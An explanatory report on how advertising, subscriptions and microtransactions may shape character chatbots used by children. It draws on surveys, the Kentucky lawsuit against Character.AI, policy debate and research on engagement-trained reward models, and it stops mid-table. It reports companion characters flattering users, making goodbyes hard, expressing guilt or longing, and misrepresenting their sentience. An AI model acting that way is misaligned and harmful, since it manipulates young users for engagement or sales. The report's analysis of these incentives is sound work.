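# How revenue models shape character chatbots used by children

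## How character chatbots are built and how they earn money

A character chatbot is an AI system that converses as a persistent persona, or "character", written by either the company or another user. The character can be a friend, a romantic partner, a figure from fiction or a creature in a video game, and the product can be a companion app, a game or a toy. Many users are minors (people under 18). Companies earn money from these products through advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases, and people disagree about whether that income pushes companies to tune characters so that children stay longer, become more attached or spend more.

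Character chatbots are older than the technology that now runs them. In January 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published ELIZA, a program that turned users' sentences back into questions, as a psychotherapist might, and people confided in it. According to *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026), Microsoft launched Xiaoice in China in 2014, Replika appeared in 2017, and Character.AI opened a public test version in 2022, with characters created by users. By May 2026, Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users and more than 18 million characters.

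Two US states now define this kind of product in law, and their definitions differ. California's Senate Bill 243 covers systems that respond in a human-like way and are capable of meeting a user's social needs over repeated conversations. New York's statute defines the product by its behavior and covers systems that retain information between sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. California excludes bots inside video games, so a game character may fall outside its statute even if it does everything a companion app does.

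### How many minors use them

Survey figures for minors run from 13% to 90%, and most of the spread comes from what the researchers counted.

*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), by Common Sense Media, reports the best-known figure, that 72% of US teenagers had used an "AI companion" at least once. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media for families, surveyed 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. Some 52% used companions at least a few times a month. In a slide presentation of the survey, also titled *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, Robb defines companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want" and excludes homework helpers. But ChatGPT and Claude also counted if a teenager used them as companions, so 72% is not the share of teenagers on Character.AI or Replika. Robb also reports that 33% of the teenagers used companions for social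 purposes, such as practising conversation, emotional support, role-play, friendship or romance.

In November 2026, the polling company Gallup published a much larger survey that happened to produce the same percentage. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that Gallup questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. The sample included adults aged 18 to 22 and the question concerned AI in general, so the 33%, like the 72%, is not a count of minors on companion apps. Attitudes also varied widely by country. Almost half of the Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland.

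The latest US figures for younger children come from the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), which summarises Common Sense Media's October 2026 census of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. Nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds had used "an AI chatbot or companion". The share was 36% at age 9, 55% at 11 and 73% by 13, although the most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13. About 47% of teenagers and 26% of the younger group used one at least weekly. Because the census asked about chatbots and companions together, these figures are only an upper limit for character chatbots. Only 11% of teenage users and 15% of younger users enjoyed it "a lot". This gap between use and enjoyment was the widest of any screen medium in the census, which is some evidence against the idea that children find AI irresistible.

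Children also use general assistants socially. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports on a March 2026 survey of 1,204 people aged 9 to 17. The survey's examples of chatbots were all assistants, such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Among the 86% of children who used any AI, 40% had practised conversation or social skills with it and 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems, or roughly 34% and 32% of all the children surveyed. A quarter of those who had discussed their feelings sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do.

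The highest figure, 90%, is the share of students who had used any chatbot at all. It comes from a JED Foundation survey of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17, described in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). Nearly two-thirds fell into a broad category of students who used one both for schoolwork and either as a companion or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. The lowest figure, 13%, covers only frequent use in France. In *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect*, Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues (2026) asked about 2,850 chatbot users aged 13 to 17 how often they used chatbots to socialise for companionship. In France, 13% answered "often" or "almost always", compared with 30% in the United States and 34% in Brazil. Among US respondents, 40% of boys and 23% of girls frequently used chatbots for role-play, which is closer to what character chatbot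 companies sell.

About a third of American teenagers appear to have used a chatbot socially. An unknown but probably not small share of them did so with a product built around a character. Children and Screens' *AI Social Companions and Youth* cites the psychologist Anne Maheux for the finding that 41% of the top social AI products children use are marketed as companionship.

### Where a company can tune a persona

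A present-day character chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. The model can write in almost any voice, so the company has to keep it to one. Persona tuning means any change to a character's behaviour, through instructions, training, selection of replies or memory. Following one message is the easiest way to see where it can happen. Suppose a 14-year-old writes to a dragon character late in the evening, "I have to go to bed."

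The app puts that sentence into a longer text before passing it to the model. Part of this text is the character description: name, history, manner of speaking and perhaps some sample lines. Who writes the description differs between products. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined five widely used companion apps in *Playing Games with My Heart*. Replika gives each user a single companion and begins with a long questionnaire about the user's desires and mental health. Nomi has free-text boxes. On Paradot, every character has a job, a city, an age and likes, while HiWaifu and Linky mainly offer marketplaces of existing characters.

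The same text also includes system instructions, which are the company's own directions to the model and which users normally never see. They may tell the model to stay in role, refuse certain subjects, keep replies short or finish with a question. They can apply to every character at once, so a company whose service has millions of user-written characters can alter all of them within minutes by adding a single line. This is the cheapest kind of tuning and the easiest to reverse.

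Fine-tuning changes the numerical weights that determine how the model writes. The company continues the model's training on examples it has picked, such as role-play transcripts. A company that fine-tunes on its longest conversations will get a somewhat different dragon character from one that fine-tunes on conversations that reviewers judged kind or well written, even if both use the same description and instructions.

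The reward model is a second model that reads a conversation and a proposed reply, then scores the reply. A company trains it on labels that define what counts as a good reply. These may be ratings by paid reviewers, users' thumbs up and down, or records of behaviour, such as whether the user wrote back. The company can then use the scores to train the language model to write replies that score well. How much characters change when the labels measure engagement is a question for experiment.

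A company can also leave the language model unchanged and select among candidate replies. For example, the model writes four answers to the child's message, the reward model scores each, and the app sends the highest-scoring one. One candidate might wish the child good night, while another says that the dragon has a secret to tell. A reward model trained on reviewers' ratings might well score the first higher, while one trained on whether users wrote back might score the second higher. The child sees only the chosen reply and cannot tell that there were others. Writing four candidates takes about four times as much computing as writing one.

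A language model has no access to earlier conversations unless the app supplies them, so the app saves facts or summaries and adds the relevant ones to the text the model receives with later messages. The company decides what to save and when to bring it up. A saved fact about a chemistry test can prompt a kind question the next day, but it can also be used to give the user a reason to reopen the app. Rauh and colleagues write that Replika's memory features and "diary" reinforce the illusion that the character is active while the app is closed.

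Some tuning affects how a character delivers its words. Court documents filed in Texas in December 2024, which Rijo summarises, list examples from Character.AI: typing indicators, "um" and "uh", pauses that imitate a person composing a message, and voices with tone and inflection. Notifications also let characters reach users outside the conversation. Rauh and colleagues left each app alone for 4 hours and then for 25 hours, recorded any notifications, and reopened the app. On HiWaifu, closing a chat brings up a prompt to talk to similar characters. Linky sends the user unprompted messages from other apparent people or characters.

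Outsiders can see some of these layers better than others. Rauh and colleagues could document menus, notifications and shops by using the apps themselves on test phones. This method records what an app presents, but not how a child would respond to it. It also can't show which labels trained a reward model or how many candidate replies an app discarded. Much of the tuning that revenue might influence is therefore visible only from inside the company, or indirectly through changes in what characters write.

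### How the products earn money

Consumers had spent $221 million on companion apps by July 2025, across about 220 million downloads, according to data from the analytics firm Appfigures reported by Rijo. They spent $82 million in the first half of 2025, 64% more than a year before, and revenue per download rose to $1.18 from $0.52 in 2024. In the first half of 2026, romantic and adult apps alone took in $162.8 million. The top tenth of apps take 89% of revenue. None of these figures separates minors from adults.

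Fewer than 5% of character chatbot users subscribe, according to an estimate by the advertising-quality firm Deepsee.io, and companies must still pay to serve the rest. Advertising is the obvious way to recover that cost. HiWaifu plays a full-screen video advertisement each time a user opens a chat, so its revenue from these advertisements depends on the number of chats opened rather than their length. Advertisements inside a conversation can earn more the longer it continues. Several firms now sell these placements, including Kontext, which raised $10 million for this business in April 2025, and Taboola, which opened its system to outside chatbot developers in June 2026. However, the research firm EMARKETER expects more than 80% of US spending on AI advertising in 2026 to go to placements next to AI content rather than inside chats.

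Advertisers sort apps partly by their app store age ratings, which developers declare themselves. Deepsee.io found that 2,589 of 4,346 companion apps (60%) carried a rating open to minors. Of these, 1,058 were listings in Apple's store rated "4+", the tier for apps with no objectionable content. A store rating is little evidence of who uses an app. To find out, a company needs age assurance, which covers any method of establishing a user's age or age band, from identity documents to estimates based on a face or behaviour.

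A flat subscription charges the same each month no matter how much the subscriber writes. Character.AI+ cost $9.99 a month in September 2026. A company can instead meter use by giving each user a free allowance of messages and charging for more, so that its income rises with use.

Many apps also sell a virtual currency, which users spend on small items or features in purchases called microtransactions. A loot box is a purchase in which chance decides what the buyer gets. In the common form known as "gacha", players draw for characters or cards. Linky, which Rauh and colleagues describe as heavily gamified, has daily tasks and a game centre with slot-machine mini-games. A shop or prompt can be a dark pattern, which Rauh and colleagues define as an interface that steers users in ways that benefit the designer and harm the users' welfare, whether or not the designer intended it.

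Conversations are also valuable to a company because it can train its language model and its reward model on them. Chats with users who never pay may therefore improve the product for paying users. Children appear to have some idea of this. In Common Sense Media's March 2026 survey, 71% of those aged 9 to 17 correctly answered that chatbots might use what people tell them for training.

Companies judge whether a change to a character makes money by tracking engagement, retention and conversion. Engagement is how much people use the product, measured by figures such as messages sent, session length or days active. Retention is the share of users still active after a given time; for subscriptions, the equivalent is the renewal rate. Conversion is the share of free users who start to pay. To measure the effect of a particular change, companies run an A/B test, which gives random groups of users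 different versions of the product and compares the results. A test can show within days that a new instruction lengthens chats, but its effect on monthly renewals takes at least a billing cycle to appear, so a company that cares most about renewals may still base its decisions on messages sent.

### What one more message is worth

It is tempting to assume that a company always wants users to write more. Whether it does depends on who is paying and how.

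The direct value to the company of one more message from a free user is the advertising revenue it brings in minus the cost of computing the reply. In a hypothetical example, an advertisement earns $5 per thousand views, or half a cent per view, and appears after every ten messages, so each message earns 0.05 cents. If a reply costs 0.03 cents to compute, the company gains 0.02 cents per message, or 60 cents a month from a user who sends 3,000. If the app instead writes four candidate replies and chooses among them, the cost rises to about 0.12 cents per message, and the company loses $2.10 a month on the same user. If the advertisement plays only when a chat opens, a longer chat brings in no extra advertising revenue.

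A subscriber who pays a flat monthly fee has already paid for the month, so another message only adds to the company's costs unless it makes renewal more likely. In another illustrative example, a $10 monthly subscription with $3 of computing costs leaves a margin of $7. If 80% of subscribers renew each month, the company expects to earn $7 per subscriber in the first month, 80% of $7 in the second, 80% of that in the third, and so on. The expected total is the margin divided by the share of subscribers who leave each month, or $7 / (1 − 0.80) = $35 per subscriber.

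Suppose the company then tunes the character so that subscribers write more, at an added cost of $1 a month.

| Illustrative subscriber | Monthly margin | Monthly renewal | Value over the subscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $7 | 80% | $35 |
| Heavier use, renewal unchanged | $6 | 80% | $30 |
| Heavier use, break-even | $6 | about 83% | $35 |
| Heavier use, stronger renewal | $6 | 85% | $40 |
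| Lighter use, renewal unchanged | $9 | 80% | $45 |

As the break-even row shows, a company whose margin falls is worse off unless the share of subscribers who leave each month falls by at least the same proportion. If the margin drops by one-seventh, from $7 to $6, monthly departures must also fall by one-seventh, from 20% to about 17%. Critics of engagement tend to overlook the case in the last row, a subscriber who pays every month but seldom writes. This subscriber is the most profitable, as long as writing less does not lead to cancelling. With a $9 margin, the renewal rate could fall to about 74% before the company was worse off than at the start.

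Thinner margins make heavy use harder to justify. If an app store kept 30% of the $10, the starting margin would be $4 and the subscriber would be worth $20. An extra dollar of computing would then take a quarter of the margin, and renewal would have to rise from 80% to 85% to break even. The example leaves out the cost of finding customers, but its size is plausible. A subscriber who pays $10 a month and renews at 80% pays $50 in total, so the $1.18 per download that Appfigures found would mean that about 2.4% of downloads become subscriptions, which is consistent with Deepsee.io's figure of under 5%.

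Charging per message gives a company the clearest incentive to prolong chats, because it earns the price of each paid message minus the computing cost. If the company sells virtual currency instead, a message is worth something only if it leads towards a purchase, so the incentive is to encourage spending, and time matters mainly as an opportunity to sell. The company loses money on a character that chats pleasantly for hours without selling anything, but may profit from one that brings up a new outfit after five minutes.

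Most minors are probably free users, since few users of any age subscribe and many children can't pay on their own. But a free user may later start paying. If longer chats raise the chance of that by one percentage point, they are worth an extra 35 cents per user based on the numbers above, enough to make up for some chats that lose money on advertising alone.

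## Three views of what revenue does to characters

An incentive to prolong chats changes what a character writes only if someone at the company acts on it, the tuning works, and no stronger consideration, such as fear of a lawsuit, overrides it. People who argue about children's chatbots disagree mostly about these conditions and fall roughly into three camps. Child-safety groups and many state attorneys general take the engagement view, in which companies that earn money from attention or attachment will produce characters that act clingy with children. Chatbot companies and some think tanks take the demand view, in which revenue has a weak or mixed effect and characters mostly give users what they ask for. Some consumer regulators and researchers on dark patterns are closer to a sales view, in which the problem is a set of selling techniques and it matters little whether a menu, a salesperson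 or a character uses them.

### The engagement view

Testifying for Common Sense Media before the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Torney (2025) asked lawmakers to protect young people from "platforms that profit from their emotional dependency" and warned that voluntary commitments would not be enough. The charge in Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026), a policy paper on companion bots, is that companies often "operate on an engagement model": they make bots seem human and have them flatter users excessively, which creates attachment and dependence. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation locates the cause in training, which it says teaches chatbots to affirm users "to maximize engagement". As a set of premises, the argument runs:

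1. A company earns more, now or later, when users write more, return more often or feel more attached.
2. The company can measure these things and tune its characters to increase them.
3. Characters tuned in this way will flatter users, profess feelings for them and make it hard to leave, because people respond to such behaviour.
4. Children respond more strongly than adults and are worse at noticing what is going on.
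5. A company that holds back alone will lose users to its rivals, so the pressure continues until the law removes it.

The most detailed case for this view is Kentucky Attorney General Russell Coleman's *Complaint* (2026) against Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. The complaint, filed on January 8, 2026, contains allegations, not findings. In Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), lawyers at O'Melveny call it the first state action against an AI chatbot and a template for other states.

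Kentucky alleges that Character.AI's characters, some of them taken from *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*, entice children in a way that "prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing". The company allegedly adds characters to follow demand and market trends, including holiday promotions, so that users visit and stay. It also allegedly made characters seem human to manipulate users' behaviour by drawing out emotional responses. Kentucky claims the company knew that replies imitating friendship, empathy and trust would "attract, engage, and retain underage users", including children under 13. Coleman cites a 2025 health advisory from the American Psychological Association to show that minors are more vulnerable than adults. The association warned that adolescents are less likely than adults to question a bot's accuracy and intent, and may struggle to tell simulated empathy from human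 understanding.

Coleman describes several ways the company turns attachment into money. It sells a subscription whose benefits include characters with better memory. It allegedly used "engagement metrics, behavioral cues, and emotional disclosures" from children's chats to train its language model and to generate subscription revenue. It licensed its technology to Google. Its founders also raised venture capital, and Coleman alleges that they put rapid growth and "future profits" ahead of safety. The earlier calculation of the value of one more message leaves out investors' money. A start-up funded by investors can lose money on every message and still want more of them, because a growing audience helps it raise the next round.

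Kentucky's complaint says that Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide in February 2024 at age 14, had taken out the monthly subscription, and that a character had encouraged him to engage exclusively with it. Kentucky takes this account from the lawsuit his mother, Megan Garcia, brought against the company. The account connects attachment with payment in a single case, but it can't show that the company tuned the character to produce either.

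That connection is the least supported part of the complaint's public version. Kentucky alleges that the company used chats and engagement metrics in training, but does not specify which replies the training rewarded. Many of the other allegations concern missing or failed safeguards: no age verification until late 2025, filters that failed and a lack of warnings. A company that had never measured engagement could also have rushed out a product with these flaws. Some of the relevant evidence may be under seal, however. Kentucky alleges that the company tracks usage by age group, including declared users under 13, and the next paragraph is redacted in the public version.

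Coleman describes a "race to create and then dominate" the market for AI companions and quotes Shazeer's wish in 2023 to "launch as fast as we can". Character.AI later restrained itself by ending open-ended chat for users under 18 in November 2025. When the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, a coalition of 40 attorneys general warned the court that nothing required these limits and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

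Chen and Hiniker (2026) reach a similar position in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* by comparing AI companions with human relationships. They argue that human partners meet each other's needs out of mutual interest, while an AI companion is run by a business that profits "when users invest in the relationship". They draw on research by Denegri-Knott and colleagues, who found that social media platforms encourage people to put emotional effort into keeping up friendships through likes, shares and messages. Users tend to see this effort as a normal part of friendship rather than a result of design, which makes it hard to regulate. Companion app companies have a further advantage because they control the other party. They can have the "friend" write that it has missed the user, whereas a social network can only remind a user that a friend has posted something.

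Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions when they were 18 to 25. They describe companions that coaxed users to keep talking and claimed to need their care. Interviews and chat logs can document such replies, but the profit motive behind them has to be inferred. Applying that explanation to minors requires a further inference, because the study covers only relationships people had as adults.

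### The demand view

Character.AI's own description of its product is almost the reverse of Kentucky's. "The user-created Characters on our site are intended for entertainment," a spokesperson told Fortune (2025), adding that people use them for fan fiction and role-play and that every chat carries a disclaimer. Companies and their defenders rarely set the whole argument out in one place. Its strongest form has these premises:

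1. Users write many of the characters and choose which ones to talk to, so a character's manner reflects their tastes more than the company's accounts.
2. Long chats cost money to run and teenagers spend little, so keeping them talking is often poor business.
3. Harm to children brings lawsuits, investigations and bad publicity, which give a company strong reasons for restraint.
4. Some young users benefit, and often from the same warmth and availability that critics object to.

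If these are right, changing how companies earn money would do little to change characters, and it might cost children something useful.

Kentucky disputes the point about authorship. Coleman concedes that users write character descriptions, but argues that the words a child reads come from a model whose training and safety filters the company controls. Both sides are partly right, and in principle their claims could be tested by running the same description of a dragon on different companies' models. If the dragon is clingy on one model and relaxed on another, the company's choices matter. If it is clingy on all of them, the person who wrote the description matters more, though the company still decides which characters to recommend.

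The most developed defence of demand is *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank. Ambrose argues that policymakers are making a scapegoat of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. Ambrose cites a study in *Science* in which users preferred sycophantic models even when the models gave bad advice, and compares this with Meta's decision in 2023 to let people switch off algorithmic feeds, when many users turned out to prefer the algorithmic feeds. Ambrose also considers sycophancy too vague to ban, since users disagree about what is polite and what is flattery, and notes that Anthropic classed only 9% of its chatbot's answers as sycophantic.

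The 9% comes from a general assistant, so it is weak evidence about companionship products. The *Science* result is more important, and it helps both sides. If people prefer flattery even when it comes with bad advice, a company that selects the replies users like best will get more flattery, whether or not anyone planned it. This mostly explains how ordinary product testing could produce a harmful character, as the engagement view claims. The two sides still disagree about whether giving users what they prefer serves them, which is harder to assume for a 13-year-old than for an adult.

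Ambrose also objects to talk of chatbot "addiction". Every cigarette contains the same dangerous compounds, while chatbots differ from one another, and research does not show them causing health damage on the scale of tobacco. This is a fair answer to the comparison with tobacco, but it doesn't address the narrower claim that some companies tune characters to keep children talking. That claim could be true even if no child met a clinical definition of addiction.

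There is too little evidence to support the claim that heavy use is unprofitable. The worked examples of chats that lose money were hypothetical, and Deepsee.io's estimate of how few users subscribe covers all ages, so neither establishes what a typical teenager costs or spends. Minors who never pay may also produce valuable data. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that the chats of 2.1 million minors were among the assets due for auction in Character.AI's bankruptcy. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of user data, and the company announced in December 2026 that the accounts and data of users under 18 would not go to the buyer.

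Ambrose sees advertising mainly as a way to keep services free, and argues that a ban on targeted advertising would take away free or cheap resources, which would affect poorer families most. Ambrose also says that advertisers generally pay to reach an age group, not to get children's personal data. These arguments leave open whether advertising changes what characters write. On the narrower risk that a chatbot slips paid recommendations into a conversation, Ambrose wants companies to label them, as search engines do.

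There is better evidence that scandal is expensive. The Contrarian's *Children in the Machine* reports that one Texas family's case over Character.AI ended in January 2026 with a settlement for an undisclosed amount. The O'Melveny lawyers note that some chatbot companies have already changed their policies to prepare for investigations. In a statement quoted in Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (2026), Character.AI called its restrictions on minors "extraordinary steps for our company" and said they were more conservative than those of its peers.

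The threat of liability does seem to change products, but in Character.AI's case it came two years after launch and after a child's death. Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022. According to Kentucky, on October 22, 2024, the day Garcia sued, the company announced a self-harm pop-up and a notice that appears after an hour's use, and it let minors keep using open-ended chat for another 13 months.

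It also works only if families can sue, which the company contested. In January 2025 Character.AI, Google and the founders asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss Garcia's case. They argued mainly that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, including "speech allegedly resulting in suicide", as quoted by Futurism. Judge Anne Conway denied the motion on May 21, 2025, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). She was "not prepared to hold" that such output is speech. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* describes her analysis on this point as cursory. The First Amendment argument concerns what the law may punish and would apply whether or not a character was tuned for profit, so it is not evidence about how revenue affects characters.

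The benefits to young users are plausible but mostly unmeasured. ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) lists tutoring without judgement, help with processing emotions, and a "safe forum" for trying out sides of one's personality. Ambrose adds that companions are available at any hour, including when no trusted adult is, and cites a 2025 Stanford study in which one in eight adolescents used chatbots for mental-health advice. That figure covers chatbots in general and doesn't show whether the advice helped. Ambrose acknowledges that the effects are under-researched and asks Congress to fund studies of children in particular.

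Two essays on the website Techdirt present the constitutional side of the case. In *Don't Ban Kids From Using Chatbots*, Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom argues that minors have a right to receive what chatbots write. He says bills that forbid chatbots from offering friendship or emotional bonds restrict speech based on its content, so a government would have to show that no milder measure would work. Jung thinks parental controls or safeguards against sexual conversations would be enough.

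Keith Fentonmiller, who spent more than two decades as an advertising lawyer at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), goes further in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, from July 2026. The FTC had proposed that steering a model towards goals users do not expect is probably deceptive. Fentonmiller replies that such steering is editing, which the Supreme Court protects in video games and on social media. He is writing about accuracy and does not discuss children's characters or revenue. By his reasoning, though, instructing a dragon character to end every reply on a cliffhanger would also be editing. Fentonmiller still approves of the FTC's case against DoNotPay, a company that promoted a "robot lawyer" as comparable to a human professional. His argument therefore still allows regulators to police the claims a company makes to sell its chatbot.

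### The sales view

The FTC has also given chatbot companies guidance on selling. A company offering a human-like service "shouldn’t manipulate people via the attachments formed with that service", it wrote in a passage reproduced in JD Supra's *The FTC's five don'ts for companies using AI chatbots*, and its example was getting people to pay for more services. The guidance leaves attachment itself alone and objects to using it for a sale. Generalised, this becomes an argument of its own:

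1. Some techniques get people to spend money or time by exploiting what they overlook or find hard to resist, such as rewards at unpredictable intervals, countdowns, disguised advertising and guilt.
2. A technique does the same work in a shop menu, in a game or in a character's reply.
3. Regulators can define a technique and forbid it without proving why a company used it, or even that anyone at the company chose it.
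4. The law on games and consumer protection already works in this way, so it is a better model than a law against engagement or against companionship.

The third of these premises comes from dark pattern research, because the definition that Rauh and colleagues use does not depend on intent. It can therefore cover a sales pitch that a language model produced and no employee wrote. Chen and Hiniker extend the idea to what they call Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns, designs that "exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships" to benefit the product at the user's expense. They attribute such designs to the profit motive, as in the engagement view, but their definition would also apply to a free product.

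They also cite dating apps as a precedent. Some sent notifications such as "someone likes you" to bring people back or sell them a subscription. Match Group, one of the companies involved, is now under a permanent FTC order that restricts deceptive advertising and requires clearer disclosures and easier cancellation. The order covers the company's sales practices but doesn't limit how long people can use its apps.

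Even opponents of regulating engagement accept some of this. Ambrose, who rejects bans on sycophancy and time limits, writes that loot boxes, random tokens, daily log-in rewards and timed rewards exploit children's inability to see that someone is manipulating them into spending or playing longer. One of Ambrose's examples is a companion that becomes "sad" or "emotionally distant" when a user fails to log in. Ambrose prefers parental controls to prohibition, but describes the problem in much the same way as people who want the law to forbid these techniques.

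Kentucky's litigation shows how broadly existing law might apply. Coleman has also sued TikTok under the state's consumer protection act, alleging that its infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and recommendations exploit minors. A county court let the state try to prove those claims, as State AG Report's *TikTok Can’t Scroll Past Kentucky’s Lawsuit* describes. The court rejected TikTok's defences under the First Amendment and Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Coleman relies on the same consumer protection act against Character.AI, so consumer law is the main legal tool for the engagement view.

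The approach fits purchases better than it fits conversation. An inspector can check a loot box's price, its odds and when it was sold. But suppose a character writes "I was lonely without you" two days before a subscription renews. No one has offered anything for sale, and the same sentence on another day might be harmless role-play that the user asked for. Such pleas are also harder to list in a statute than reward schedules are, because a language model can phrase them in any number of ways.

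Deception is also an awkward fit. *FTC Frames AI Output Steering as a Potential Section 5 Risk* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that, under the FTC's July 2026 proposal, a company creates the relevant expectation by presenting its system as accurate, objective or directed by the user. A company that sells its characters as fiction has promised none of these. It might still be acting unfairly, which is a separate claim under consumer law that Kentucky also makes.

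Legal scholars have not agreed on how to classify AI companions. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* (2026) surveys proposals to treat them as consumer products, online platforms, medical tools, something like relationships, or agents acting for the user. Scholars of product liability argue that companies may be liable for companions that foster dependence. That liability would cover even characters that sell nothing, which a law regulating sales could not do.

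### The facts in dispute

Evidence could settle much of the disagreement, though not questions of value such as how much weight to give a teenager's own preferences. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven chatbot companies to explain how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm to children, according to Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots*. Miller and Swift (2026) report in *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says* that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, thinks lawmakers need empirical evidence to sort through a debate that revolves around anecdotes and high-profile incidents. He said in June 2026 that the agency's forthcoming study could provide it. The three camps would expect different answers to five questions.

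| Question | Engagement view | Demand view | Sales view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does training for engagement change a character's behaviour? | Yes, towards flattery and resistance to goodbyes | Little, beyond what users already ask for | Possibly, but good rules need not depend on it |
| Is such behaviour on the market? | Widely, and most where income rises with use | Mainly in characters that users wrote or sought out | Mainly where a user might buy, cancel or leave |
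| Does it pay? | Yes, through use, renewals or growth | Often not, after computing and legal costs | Yes, when it leads to a purchase |
| Does it reach minors? | Yes, because age limits are weak | Less, since companies began restricting minors | Yes, in games and toys as well as companion apps |
| Which remedy works? | Limits on tuning for engagement, or on minors' access | Parental controls and industry standards | Bans on particular techniques in any product |

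The effect of training is the easiest to test. A researcher can train one copy of a model on whether users wrote back and another on ratings of quality, give both the same characters, and compare the replies. Children don't need to take part. This experiment can show that the mechanism exists, but not that a given company uses it.

Clingy characters in an app store don't by themselves show that revenue is the cause. The behaviour might come from a user's description of the character, from romantic fiction in the model's training text, or from tuning for engagement. Comparisons can help separate these causes. Revenue is a more likely explanation if characters are clingier in apps that charge by the message than in apps with a flat fee, or if they plead mostly when users say goodbye or cancel. Another comparison is with models that people run on their own computers, since no company earns money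 from those chats. If characters there are just as clingy, advertising and subscriptions are probably not the main reason.

Longer chats alone don't show whether the behaviour increases income, and figures for adults can't settle that question for children.

The chats of 2.1 million minors show that children used Character.AI in large numbers, which settles one part of the fourth question. The figure does not measure how many of them met a character that flattered them or resisted when they said goodbye, or how many still do. Kentucky alleges that children can get round the 2025 restrictions by entering a false birthdate, and says that researchers for the television programme *60 Minutes* logged in with a fake age after the company had announced the restrictions.

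A remedy may work even if its supporters are wrong about the cause. A rule against guilt-laden replies to a child's goodbye would give the same protection whether the guilt came from a reward model, a user's description or old novels. It is also possible to identify the cause correctly and choose a remedy that fails. Geist (2026), writing about proposals to keep young Canadians off AI services, expects that teenagers who lose access to ChatGPT or Claude will probably move to open-source models running locally. That would put them out of reach of advertisers, but also of most parental controls and of any company a regulator could fine.

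## Whether training for engagement changes a character's behaviour

Companies that have published on this question report that training on engagement makes users write more and return more often. They report much less about how it changes what the characters say, which is where the engagement and demand views differ. Researchers who examined this found flattery, easy agreement and, in simulations, outright manipulation. However, they mostly found these after training on users' approval rather than on how long users stayed.

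### From chat logs to a new model

Take again the 14-year-old who tells a dragon character, "I have to go to bed." That exchange can become training data in six steps.

1. The company logs the conversation, including the dragon's reply and whatever the child did next.
2. A program labels the reply. Under the simplest rule, it gets a 1 if the user wrote back and a 0 if the conversation ended there.
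3. The company trains a reward model on millions of labelled replies, so that its score estimates the probability that the user will write back.
4. The company uses these scores to select replies or to train the language model.
5. The company runs an A/B test of the new version, for example on conversation length.
6. The winner becomes the standard version. Its conversations fill the next log, and the cycle starts again.

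This process can make the dragon character clingy without anyone choosing that, and the label records whether the user wrote back, but not why. The manipulative farewells that *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) identified in live apps would count as successes even if the user answered in anger. A good reply gets a 0 if a parent took the phone away before the user could answer.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) suggests what such a label might favour. Its logs come from heavy chatbot users, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. After a message that expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation ran more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also lasted longer after a chatbot misrepresented its abilities or its sentience. This doesn't prove that such messages prolonged the chats,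 because people who are already absorbed may be more likely to bring up romance. But a reward model learns correlations, so it would probably score these messages highly either way.

### Chai's experiment

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) is the most open account of a companion company comparing different labels, though the technology it describes is now mainly of historical interest. It reports tests at Chai Research, whose app offers characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. The researchers started with GPT-J, a language model that is tiny by present standards, and fine-tuned it on novels because ordinary conversation data had made it bland.

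Irvine and colleagues drew on 50 million partial conversations and tried three kinds of label. A continuation label marked a reply as good if the user sent at least a set number of further messages, usually one or two. A retry label marked it as bad if the user pressed the button for a different answer. The third kind came from star ratings. In the main tests, the reward model chose among four candidate replies from GPT-J for each message. For users in the test group, every character's replies were chosen this way.

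New versions first went through a quick test, in which the company tracked conversation length for about twelve hours. With 12 million training examples, the continuation label lengthened conversations by 51% and the retry label by 21%. More data helped steadily, and each tenfold increase added about 11 percentage points. For the slower test of retention, the company put new users into groups of at least 10,000 and followed them for 30 days. Here are the changes relative to the same chatbot without a reward model:

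| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
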